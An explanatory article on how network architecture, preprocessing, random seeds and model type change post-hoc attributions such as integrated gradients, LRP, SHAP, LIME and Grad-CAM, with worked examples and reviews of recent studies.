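# How network architecture and data preprocessing change the explanations of deep neural networks

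## What is a post-hoc explanation, and how can a design choice change it?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, computed after training without changing the model. For a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units, the explanation is usually an attribution, which is a list of scores, one for each input variable, that divides the credit for a single output among the inputs. When the input is an image, the scores can be displayed as a saliency map, a second image whose bright areas mark the pixels with the highest scores. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) computed such a map for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores were concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, and were positive around the rim of each spot and negative inside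 it. They suggest that a retina specialist might use the map to settle a borderline grade.

The alternative to post-hoc explanation is to build a model whose structure is already readable, such as a decision tree or a linear regression. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, call this the intrinsic approach. Post-hoc methods are more general because they require little of the model, often only that it be differentiable, but this means nothing guarantees that their explanations are faithful, or correctly report what the model's output depends on. They warn that a false but convincing explanation leads to unsupported confidence in the model.

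An explanation also depends on choices made before training: the number of layers in the network, the number of units in each layer, and how the data were preprocessed. Two teams with the same data can make these choices differently and get different explanations of the same case. The difference may come from what the networks learned, how the explanation method works, or a change in the variables being scored, and each cause calls for a different response.

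Explanations can also differ when the model is fixed, which is a separate problem. Different methods often disagree about the same model, and *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) traces this mainly to the different reference points that the methods use. A single method can also give different results when the user changes its settings, and *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) found this for settings as minor as a random seed.

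### The network and the choices made before training

A feed-forward network takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and passes it through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. For a whole layer,

h⁽ˡ⁾ = φ(W⁽ˡ⁾ h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾),

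where W holds the weights, b the biases, and φ is the activation function. The most common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without φ, any stack of layers would collapse into one linear map. Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position and so produce a grid of values, a feature map, for each pattern they detect.

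Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the network's errors on example data. It starts from random weights and visits the data in random order, and a random seed fixes both. Before training, the designer chooses the depth (number of layers), the width (units per layer), the activation function and the preprocessing. The preprocessing choices are how to scale numerical inputs, how to encode categories as numbers, and whether to reduce the number of inputs or outputs. The usual tool for reducing them is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original variables with uncorrelated linear combinations of them, ordered by variance.

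### How the methods compute their scores

Let f(x) be the number we want to explain, such as a predicted price or the network's score for the class "cat". The simplest method, the gradient, scores input i by the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how steeply the output rises when that input alone increases slightly. This sensitivity can differ from the input's contribution to the output. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero because the function stops rising at x = 1.

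Gradient times input multiplies the two quantities, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model with coefficients βᵢ the score is βᵢxᵢ, exactly what the input adds to the output. SmoothGrad is a response to a different weakness, the speckled look of raw gradients on images. It averages the gradient over N copies of the input with random noise added:

(1/N) Σₙ ∇f(x + εₙ).

Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the expected value of this average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of f, if the user averages the signed gradients rather than their absolute values.

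Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of a signal. The method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This property is called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line usually approximates the integral well enough.

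Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. It treats the output f(x) as a stock of relevance and shares it out layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. Suppose unit i, with value xᵢ, contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j. The basic rule gives unit i a share in proportion to that contribution:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Layer-wise relevance propagation has many variants. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. The αβ-rule weights positive and negative contributions separately, and at α = 1 it drops the negative ones. DeepLIFT, a related method, also works backwards through the layers, but it distributes the difference between each unit's value and its value at a baseline.

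Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. Let the inputs join one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of input i is the average change in the output at the moment when i joins, taken over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here S runs over all sets of inputs that leave out i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The exact calculation needs v for all 2ᵈ sets, which is over a million at d = 20. SHAP is a family of methods that mostly approximate it. KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on partly masked inputs, while DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP average DeepLIFT or integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. All of these methods need a convention for what "absent" means. One replaces absent inputs with reference values regardless of the inputs present, and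 another replaces them with values that usually occur with the inputs present. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two conventions agree in general only when the inputs are statistically independent.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also masks parts of the input at random and records the output each time. It then fits a simple linear model to these results, giving more weight to the masked versions closest to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the scores. For images, the parts it masks are superpixels, small patches of similar neighbouring pixels.

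Grad-CAM explains convolutional networks using the feature maps Aᵏ of an intermediate layer, usually the last convolutional one. The method averages the gradient ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions to get one weight αₖ per map, computes ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), and enlarges the result to the size of the image. It therefore highlights regions, and its values do not add up to the output.

### Baselines and measures of agreement

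The baseline needs to be chosen carefully because it helps define what the scores explain. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients split the joint effect evenly and give each input a score of ½. With baseline (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1 because only x₂ differs from its baseline value. Both results are valid for their baselines. Some methods have a built-in baseline that the user doesn't choose. Gradient times input, for instance, implicitly uses zero, and what zero means depends on how the data were scaled.

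Showing that two explanations differ requires a measure of agreement, and the common measures capture different aspects of it. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the inputs by score in each explanation and correlates the ranks. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of input pairs that the two explanations order alike minus the share that they order oppositely. Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-scoring inputs that the explanations have in common, and the stricter rank agreement counts only those with the same rank in both. For saliency maps, a common procedure keeps only the pixels above a threshold in each map and computes intersection over union, the area common to both maps divided by the area that either covers. Bansal and colleagues add the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

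Measures of agreement can give very different results for the same two explanations. For example, one explanation might give four inputs the scores (5, 4, 0.1, 0) and another might give them (4, 5, 0, 0.1). The ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the scores is 0.95 and the top-2 overlap is a perfect 1, but Spearman's correlation is 0.6, Kendall's is 0.33, and rank agreement on the top two is 0. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are lower than Pearson's because they count the swap between the two near-zero scores as much as the swap at the top.

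Two explanations can also overlap by chance. Two random rankings of d inputs share on average k/d of their top k, so when k is 2 and d is 4, an overlap of one half is no better than chance. For two random maps that each keep a tenth of the pixels, the expected intersection over union is only about 0.05. Finally, an input that strongly lowered the output counts as important if a comparison ranks scores by absolute size, but comes last if it keeps the sign.

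### Three ways a design choice can act

First, a design choice can change an explanation by changing the function the network learns. Suppose two input features are nearly identical in the training data. A network that relies on one will predict as well as a network that relies on the other, but the two networks compute different functions, so a faithful explanation should differ between them.

A change of implementation alters the network's layers or weights but not the output it gives for any input. If the explanation changes, it is because the explanation method depends on how the network is built.

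After a change of variables, the scores belong to different inputs or outputs. The function f = x₁ − x₂ at the point (3, 1) has the value 2, and gradient times input gives the scores (3, −1). If we describe the same data by the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference t = x₁ − x₂, the function becomes t, and the scores are 0 for s and 2 for t. Both lists are correct and add up to 2, but we can compare them entry by entry only after translating one set of variables into the other. Principal components raise the same issue on a larger scale, and there the loadings (the weights that express a component in the original variables) provide the translation.

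Real design choices tend to combine these changes. Adding a layer changes the network's implementation and, after retraining, almost always its function. Replacing pixels with a few principal components changes both the variables and the function, since the network can no longer respond to information in the discarded components. A change of implementation is the easiest to isolate, because one can rewrite a trained network as an equivalent one without retraining.

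### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that an attribution method should give inputs the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function, a property they named implementation invariance. They argue that attribution assigns credit for an output to inputs, so a network's internal arrangement is irrelevant. They also note that a network often has more weights than it needs, so several settings of the weights produce the same function. The starting point of training may decide which setting the network reaches, and an explanation that varied with the setting would reflect an unimportant difference.

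Two small networks illustrate the property. Network A outputs x₁ − x₂ directly. Network B has a hidden layer of two units and outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(2x₂). For non-negative inputs, both ReLUs return their arguments unchanged, so B computes x₁ + x₂ − 2x₂ = x₁ − x₂. At the input (3, 1), both networks output 2.

| Method | Uses | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | derivatives of f | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
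| Gradient times input | derivatives of f | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | derivatives of f | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | values of f | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP, basic rule | internal contributions | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP, positive contributions only | internal contributions | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |

The scores in the last row come from a rule that ignores negative contributions. In network A, x₁ contributes 3 to the output and x₂ contributes −1, so x₁ receives all the relevance, 2. In network B, the hidden units have the values 4 and 2 and contribute 4 and −2 to the output, so the first unit receives all the relevance. That unit is the sum of 3 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so the relevance of 2 splits into 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. x₂ lowers the output in both networks, but it gets a positive score in network B because the subtraction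 is wired differently. Rank correlation would not detect this change, because x₁ ranks first in both networks.

Gradients avoid such effects because, by the chain rule, the derivative of f with respect to an input is the same however the layers that compute f are arranged. The same is true of integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient times input, which are calculated from gradients, and of Shapley values, KernelSHAP, LIME and plain masking, which use only the model's outputs. LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM use the network's internal computations, so the arrangement of layers can change their explanations.

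Grad-CAM fails the test. Some classifiers average their last feature maps over all positions before computing the output. If an otherwise identical network shifts those maps one step to the right, wrapping around at the edge, the averages and therefore the outputs stay the same for every image, but the Grad-CAM map moves.

The basic LRP rule agrees on A and B, and this is no coincidence. Koenen and Wright cite a proof that on ReLU networks it gives the same scores as gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey restrict the result to networks without biases, and the restriction matters, as a counterexample from Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrates. They compare

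f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)),

which are equal for every input and differ only in whether the bias of −1 sits outside or inside the first ReLU. At (3, 1) both output 1, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give (1.5, −0.5) for both. LRP, when the bias takes no share of the relevance, divides the output of f in the proportion 3 to −1, which yields (1.5, −0.5). In g the bias has already reduced the first contribution to 2, the proportion is 2 to −1, and the scores are (2, −1). DeepLIFT with a zero baseline produces the same discrepancy.

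Published accounts differ on whether LRP and DeepLIFT satisfy implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists both as violating it. A summary table by Sarpong and Commey marks LRP under its standard rules, and DeepLIFT under its Rescale rule, as satisfying it, although their text limits the claim for LRP to specific families of architecture. The counterexample shows that neither method satisfies it in general.

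The problem also arises in networks that people use. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which after training only multiply and add fixed values. Such a layer can therefore be merged into a neighbouring linear layer without changing the network's output. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) does this before running LRP because relevance is awkward to propagate through the unmerged layers. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) covers the general procedure, canonization, which replaces a network with an equivalent one that lacks the parts causing the problem. If the normalisation comes before a ReLU and is not directly next to a linear layer, the procedure first has to swap the two and replace the original ReLU with one that has an adjusted threshold.

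Attention layers, the core of the transformers behind current language models, multiply several quantities together. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the output, but it can change the LRP scores. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), You, Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), which equals 24. An LRP rule that halves the relevance at each multiplication gives the scores (6, 6, 12) if the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, and (12, 6, 6) if it computes x₁(x₂x₃). They also trained a small, simplified attention network on images of handwritten digits and evaluated its matrix product in both orders with the same weights. Scores from AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, correlated at only 0.79 between the two orders, compared with 1.0 for integrated gradients. The network lacked the softmax step of ordinary attention, so the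 size of the effect in a full transformer is unknown.

The same experiment suggests that an invariant method is not necessarily faithful. You and colleagues also scored each pixel by leave-one-out, setting it to zero and recording the change in output. Integrated gradients, which is perfectly invariant, correlated with those scores at −0.37. Leave-one-out has its own convention for absence and is not a definitive test, but the point does not depend on it, because a method that gave every input the same score regardless of the model would be implementation invariant and useless.

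Invariance holds only when both models are explained under the same setup, as *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) specifies. For the methods here, that means the same baseline and settings. For methods that sample at random, the setup also includes the random draws, as *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) states for its own technique. The two networks must also agree wherever the method evaluates them, which can be well outside the data. Networks A and B are identical only for non-negative inputs. At (3, −1), A outputs 4 and B outputs 2, so SmoothGrad with enough noise to push x₂ below zero would average over points where the networks differ, and its scores for them would diverge even at (3, 1). If an invariant method, run with identical settings on identical variables, gives two networks different scores, their functions must differ somewhere among the points it used, even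 if their predictions match on every example in the test set.

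## Do equally accurate networks give the same explanation?

Equally accurate networks often give different explanations of the same case. Accuracy counts the errors on a test set, and many different functions can make the same number of errors. Statisticians call the models that predict about equally well the Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of one murder. If L(f) is the prediction error of a model f, f* is the best model of its kind and ε is a small tolerance, the Rashomon set contains every f with

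L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε.

The set of equally accurate models can be large even when the models are very simple. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation ρ is 0.99. The mean squared difference between the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ is then 2(1 − ρ) = 0.02, or 2% of the variance of either output. The two models will have almost the same accuracy, but an attribution method assigns all the credit to x₁ in f and all of it to x₂ in g. The mixtures ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂, with a between 0 and 1, predict about as well and divide the credit in every possible proportion.

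A Bank of England staff working paper, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2023), describes Dong and Rudin's study of models that predicted about equally well whether a defendant would reoffend. Models that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. An explanation of any one of these models could be correct about the model and still mislead a reader about the data.

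Retraining a network with a new random seed can also produce a different member of the Rashomon set. We can therefore attribute a difference in explanations to a design choice, such as the architecture, only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same design with different seeds.

### When only the training run changes

In *Agree to Disagree* (2022), Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed retrained networks with the same architecture and training examples, changing only the random seed, the order of the training images or the rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training. The two tasks were recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and detecting oedema, a build-up of fluid, in 77,483 chest X-rays. The researchers explained the networks' predictions with SHAP and integrated gradients.

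To compare two networks, they collected both networks' explanations of the test images and trained a logistic regression to tell which network each explanation came from. If this classifier is right in a fraction M of cases, the separability of the two networks is

S = 2|M − 0.5|,

and consistency is 1 minus the average of S over all pairs of networks. A classifier that can only guess (M = 0.5) gives a consistency of 1, and one that is always right gives 0.

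On the digits, consistency was close to 0. When convolutional networks were trained from different seeds, the classifier could tell their SHAP scores apart 97 to 98% of the time. Across all the training changes, consistency was 0.07 for a network with two convolutional layers and 0 for the deeper ResNet18. ResNet18's accuracy still stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of 99.4%. On the X-rays, a DenseNet-121 network that was about 76% accurate had a consistency of 0.33.

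Consistency measures how hard it is for the classifier to tell which network produced an explanation, so a value of 0.33 doesn't mean that a third of the explanation stays the same. Suppose one corner pixel always scores exactly 0 in network A and 0.01 in network B, and all the other scores are equal. The classifier could identify the network from that pixel alone, so consistency would be 0, even though the two maps would look identical and correlate almost perfectly. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the classifier has many chances to find such a difference. Watson and colleagues chose the measure to detect small differences that ordinary similarity measures miss. Their results show that a classifier can distinguish the explanations of retrained networks, but they don't measure how much those explanations differ.

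Watson and colleagues compared the explanations from two versions of the X-ray network and found differences both in clinically important areas, such as the lungs and heart, and in the background of the image. They suggest that the background differences arise because each training run picks up different spurious correlations.

Consistency was even lower with integrated gradients, at 0 for the digit network with two convolutional layers and 0.17 for the X-ray network. Watson and colleagues think this is probably because integrated gradients are calculated from the network's weights. But integrated gradients are implementation invariant, which means they depend only on the function a network computes. If the settings are the same, different scores therefore mean that the retrained networks compute different functions. This supports the paper's main conclusion, that the inconsistency comes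 from the models and not from the explanation methods, better than some of the paper's own evidence. For example, Watson and colleagues found that two retrained networks had similar last layers but different earlier layers, which can happen even when networks compute the same function.

Kumar and colleagues allow a direct comparison between the effect of the seed and the effect of a design choice. They trained networks to predict credit card default from the records of 30,000 customers in Taiwan, using four seeds, two lengths of training, three learning rates, two optimisers and three sizes of hidden layer (4, 10 or 20 units). This makes 144 possible combinations. They explained the networks with DeepSHAP and calculated the mean absolute difference between the scores of each pair. They then rescaled the results so that the most similar pair had a similarity of 100 and the least similar pair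 had 0. Finally, they fitted the regression

similarity = b + Σₖ wₖdₖ,

where dₖ is 1 if the two networks differ in setting k and 0 if they don't. The coefficient wₖ estimates how much a difference in that setting changes the similarity of the explanations.

They repeated the procedure on the daily returns of 75 large British companies, using two kinds of recurrent network, LSTM and GRU, which read a sequence step by step and carry information forward. They tested the networks on one period before the 2007–08 financial crisis and one during it.

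| Task and network | Effect of a different seed | Effect of a different hidden layer size |
|---|---|---|
| Credit default, feed-forward | −3.9 | −3.7 |
| Stock returns before the crisis, LSTM | −6.4 | −3.8 |
| Stock returns before the crisis, GRU | −8.0 | −3.7 |
| Stock returns during the crisis, LSTM | −6.4 | −3.7 |
| Stock returns during the crisis, GRU | −7.4 | −3.2 |

Changing the seed reduced the similarity of the explanations about as much as changing the width did in the credit data, and about twice as much in the stock data. Someone who compared the explanations of one network with 4 hidden units and one with 20 could easily mistake the effect of the seed for an effect of width. However, the result covers only very small networks. The standard errors, roughly 0.6 to 1.1 points, are also probably too small, because the regression treats pairs of networks as independent even though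 each network appears in many pairs.

Kumar and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that the networks make similar predictions but have different explanations. In the credit data, the regression constant b is 73.9 for predictions and 52.8 for explanations, which they interpret to mean that predictions are about 1.4 times as similar as explanations. The two constants can't be compared this way because they rescaled the two indexes separately. A single pair of networks with very different predictions would define 0 on the prediction index and push every other pair towards 100.

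They also linked networks whose predictions were strongly correlated, did the same for explanations, and counted the links. Predictions produced more links than explanations in the credit data, but fewer for the stock networks before the crisis.

The credit networks were also barely more accurate than a model that predicted "no default" for everyone, scoring about 78 to 80% against its 77.88%. Kumar and colleagues kept the networks above 78% and ranked the inputs by importance in each. The customer's most recent repayment status came first in 34% of the networks and last in another 34%, while the customer's sex came first in about a tenth. Some of this disagreement may come from networks that had learned almost nothing, since the 78% threshold excludes few of them. A network with a very low learning rate may have hardly changed from its random initial weights, in which case its explanation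 would describe a nearly random function.

DeepSHAP, like the DeepLIFT method it is based on, isn't implementation invariant, which means it can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore come from differences in implementation. Kumar and colleagues also note that DeepSHAP's approximation errors can build up as it works back through the layers.

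### When the architecture changes

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, measured how explanations vary between runs and between architectures in one experiment. They wanted to know whether networks that predict how authentic an AI-generated image looks to people can reveal which cues people use. They used 1,367 images with authenticity ratings from 25 people. They took six image networks already trained for other purposes, froze them, and added a small new network, the head, to predict the average rating. For each architecture they trained ten heads, each with different initial weights and a different split of the images into training and test sets.

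The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, before and after removing what the image quality ratings can account for. The last two columns give the average correlation between explanations from different runs. Barlow Twins is a training method, used here to train a ResNet50 network.

| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | After removing quality | Agreement between runs, Grad-CAM | Agreement between runs, LIME |
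|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Explanations from different runs of the same architecture were similar, but less so in the most important pixels. With Grad-CAM, the top 5% of pixels had an average intersection over union of 0.41 for DenseNet161 and 0.81 for VGG16. Two random maps would score about 0.03.

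Agreement between architectures was much weaker. Correlations between maps from different architectures were low to moderate for Grad-CAM and low for LIME. Re Depaolini and Hasson also used a masking method that covers square patches of the image and records how the prediction changes. Maps from this method were almost uncorrelated between architectures, except for the two VGG networks, whose maps had a correlation of 0.35.

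Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps from each architecture for Grad-CAM and LIME before comparing architectures, which removes most of the variation between runs. If single runs correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of ten as 10r/(1 + 9r). This is 0.97 for DenseNet161 and 0.98 for EfficientNetB3, the two least consistent networks under Grad-CAM. If both networks had the same underlying map, their average maps should correlate at about √(0.97 × 0.98), or 0.98. The measured correlations were far below that, so variation between these runs can't explain the disagreement.

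However, the runs varied less than they would have with full retraining. All ten runs of an architecture shared the same frozen layers, so the feature maps in the Grad-CAM formula stayed the same and only their weights could change. The experiment also used only one pretrained network per architecture, so it didn't measure how much explanations might differ between, for example, two ResNet152 networks pretrained from different seeds. The result is strong evidence that different pretrained networks lead to different explanations, but weaker evidence that their architecture is the reason.

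The explanations also come from slightly altered networks. Before computing them, Re Depaolini and Hasson removed feature maps from the last convolutional layer if doing so improved predictions on the images used for the explanations. This removed about 8% of the feature maps in EfficientNetB3 and 41% in DenseNet161.

The explanations could differ because the networks learned different functions or because the explanation methods respond to how the networks are built. Grad-CAM alone can't distinguish these causes because it isn't implementation invariant, meaning it can give different maps for networks that compute the same function. LIME and masking use only the networks' outputs, and their explanations also showed little agreement between networks. LIME's linear models fitted the networks only moderately well, with an average R² between 0.44 and 0.60, but its maps were similar from run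 to run, so noise in LIME is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

The ratings are further evidence that the networks compute different functions. Authenticity and quality ratings correlate at 0.84, and after controlling for quality, the VGG networks' predictions are almost unrelated to authenticity. EfficientNetB3 predicts the ratings slightly less well than the VGG networks, but its predictions are still related to authenticity even with quality controlled for. Faithful explanations of these networks should therefore differ.

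Agreement between the explanations from different runs is also a poor indicator of whether a prediction is accurate. The images with the most consistent Grad-CAM maps did not have significantly smaller prediction errors in any of the six architectures.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, studied how a network's explanations change as it trains. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes (normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity). They kept the pretrained layers frozen for the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), then fine-tuned some of them for the next ten. They compared each network's explanation maps from epochs 8 and 19, using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points, so no map could have changed because the network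 had corrected a mistake.

They used LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in a feature map by its own gradient instead of using one average for the whole map, and Grad-CAM++ calculates the weights from higher-order derivatives. To measure overlap, they rescaled each explanation map to run from 0 to 1, kept the area above 0.2, and computed intersection over union. They also calculated the correlation between the full maps.

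| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

The network with the most stable explanations, as measured by overlap, is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that it makes no sense to call a network's explanations stable without naming the explanation method. They want journals to require at least two methods for claims of stability, and regulators to require medical device makers to specify their method.

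Their data support a stronger warning, because the ranking of the networks also depends on how agreement is measured. ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap but the highest correlation under both methods. One possible reason is that overlap favours maps that cover a large area. Two unrelated maps that each cover a fraction p of the image have an expected intersection over union of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.78 when p is seven eighths. InceptionV3's high overlap might therefore mean only that its maps are diffuse, and we would need to know their average area to rule this out.

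It is also unclear whether the ranking would hold if the networks were retrained. The paper's main text mentions no repeated training runs, and the differences between architectures are statistically significant only with respect to variation across images, not across random seeds. The networks also aren't quite equally accurate, at 97.3% for InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 and 93.6% for DenseNet201.

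Elangovan and Ting suggest architectural causes for the pattern. In DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers, which may lead the network to reuse features and so keep its explanations similar under both methods. InceptionV3 processes the image at several scales in parallel, and the two methods may respond differently to those pathways. ResNet has shortcuts that let a signal skip layers, which may let it reorganise more during fine-tuning. They call these ideas hypotheses, and their experiment can't test them because the three networks differ in many other ways. They still recommend DenseNet201 for medical uses where explanations matter, but results from three networks aren't enough to support that recommendation.

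The main claim has stronger support, because the image-authenticity study contains a similar reversal and had ten runs per architecture. Under Grad-CAM, EfficientNetB3's explanations were more consistent between runs than DenseNet161's, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.78. Under LIME the order reversed, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.85. The overlap of the top 5% of pixels showed the same reversal. Which architecture has more stable explanations can therefore depend on the explanation method, even when stability is measured across training runs.

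None of these experiments separates the effect of the architecture from the effect of the prediction, because two networks rarely give exactly the same output for an image. The next section describes a causal study of 30,000 networks that addresses this problem.

### When the type of model changes

Both studies of retraining also tested simpler models and found their explanations much more stable. Watson and colleagues tested a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin, and its SHAP explanations had a consistency of 0.94 on the digits. In the credit data, Kumar and colleagues found that a logistic regression's coefficients barely changed between fitting procedures, while the networks' SHAP scores varied widely and sometimes changed sign.

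Support vector machines and penalised logistic regressions give stable explanations because fitting them means solving an optimisation problem with essentially one best solution, so the seed and the order of the data have little effect. This stability doesn't make the explanation a better guide to the data. Given the two nearly identical inputs from the start of this section, a penalised regression would divide the credit between them the same way every time, even though models that divide it differently predict about as well. The support vector machine was also less accurate than most of the networks, at about 94% against 98% or more.

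These comparisons show how much explanations vary within each type of model, but not whether a network's explanations agree with a simpler model's. The March 2026 preprint *Explanation Lottery* compares explanations across types of model, treating models as equivalent when they assign the same class label. It reports substantial disagreement in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets.

Sharing a label is a weak form of equivalence. A classifier usually computes a continuous score and reports a class according to whether the score is above a threshold, and SHAP normally explains the score. Take two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, and two models with the scores

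A = 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and B = x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5,

which both predict "yes" when the score is above zero.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score of A | Score of B | Label from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | no |
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| (1, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | yes |

Models A and B assign the same label to every possible input, and their scores are equal at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, the Shapley values at (1, 1) are (2, 1) for A and (1, 2) for B, so the two explanations rank the features in opposite orders. Both explanations are correct, because x₁ has twice the effect of x₂ on A's score and half the effect of x₂ on B's.

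The two models get the same explanation if we explain the label instead of the score. The label is "yes" whenever at least one input is 1. If we code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the first input added always changes the label from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing, so each input gets a Shapley value of ½ in both models. The earlier attributions disagreed because they explained the size of the score, which differs between the models.

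The same reasoning applies to real comparisons between networks, decision trees and linear models. Exact Shapley values with fixed background data are implementation invariant, so if two models get different values, their functions must differ, though perhaps only on artificial combinations of inputs that never occur in the test data. Different values are not evidence of an error in SHAP.

Some disagreement can also come from how people run the method. A user might explain one model's probability and another's log-odds, the scale on which a logistic regression is linear, so the scores would refer to different outputs. Software also tends to use different approximations for different types of model, and their errors may differ. A careful comparison would use the same background data and output scale for every model, and would measure how often two separately trained models of the same type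 disagree. Without that measurement, we can't tell how much of a disagreement rate such as 35.4% comes from the type of model and how much would appear after retraining the same type.

How a user should interpret disagreement between explanations depends on what they want to know. A bank that has to explain why its model rejected an applicant, for example, needs a faithful explanation of that model. That explanation isn't wrong just because an equally accurate model would have different reasons, but the reasons did depend partly on which model the bank happened to choose. Kumar and colleagues warn that a developer could exploit this by training many equally accurate models and deploying the one with the most acceptable-looking explanation, such as an explanation in which the applicant's sex seems unimportant. They recommend that developers train a range of competing models before deployment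 and check how much the explanations vary.

Conflicting explanations are a harder problem for researchers who use networks to learn about the world. Re Depaolini and Hasson wanted to know which parts of an image make it look authentic to people, but their networks gave several incompatible answers. One of the answers could still be right, or each could capture a different cue, and the networks' accuracy doesn't show which is the case. Re Depaolini and Hasson therefore conclude that a single network's explanation is weak evidence about human judgment, and that choosing between explanations would require evidence from people.

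## How much of an explanation comes from the design rather than the prediction?

An untrained network has random weights, so its explanations can't reflect anything learned from data. If a method produces nearly the same saliency map for a trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture, the map must come mostly from the image, the architecture and the method's calculations, which are the same in both cases.

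Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values and compared the maps from before and after. They randomised the layers cumulatively from output to input (cascading randomisation), and also one at a time. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They used Inception v3, a large network that classifies ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on MNIST digits and Fashion MNIST clothing images.

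Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting gradient by the Grad-CAM map.

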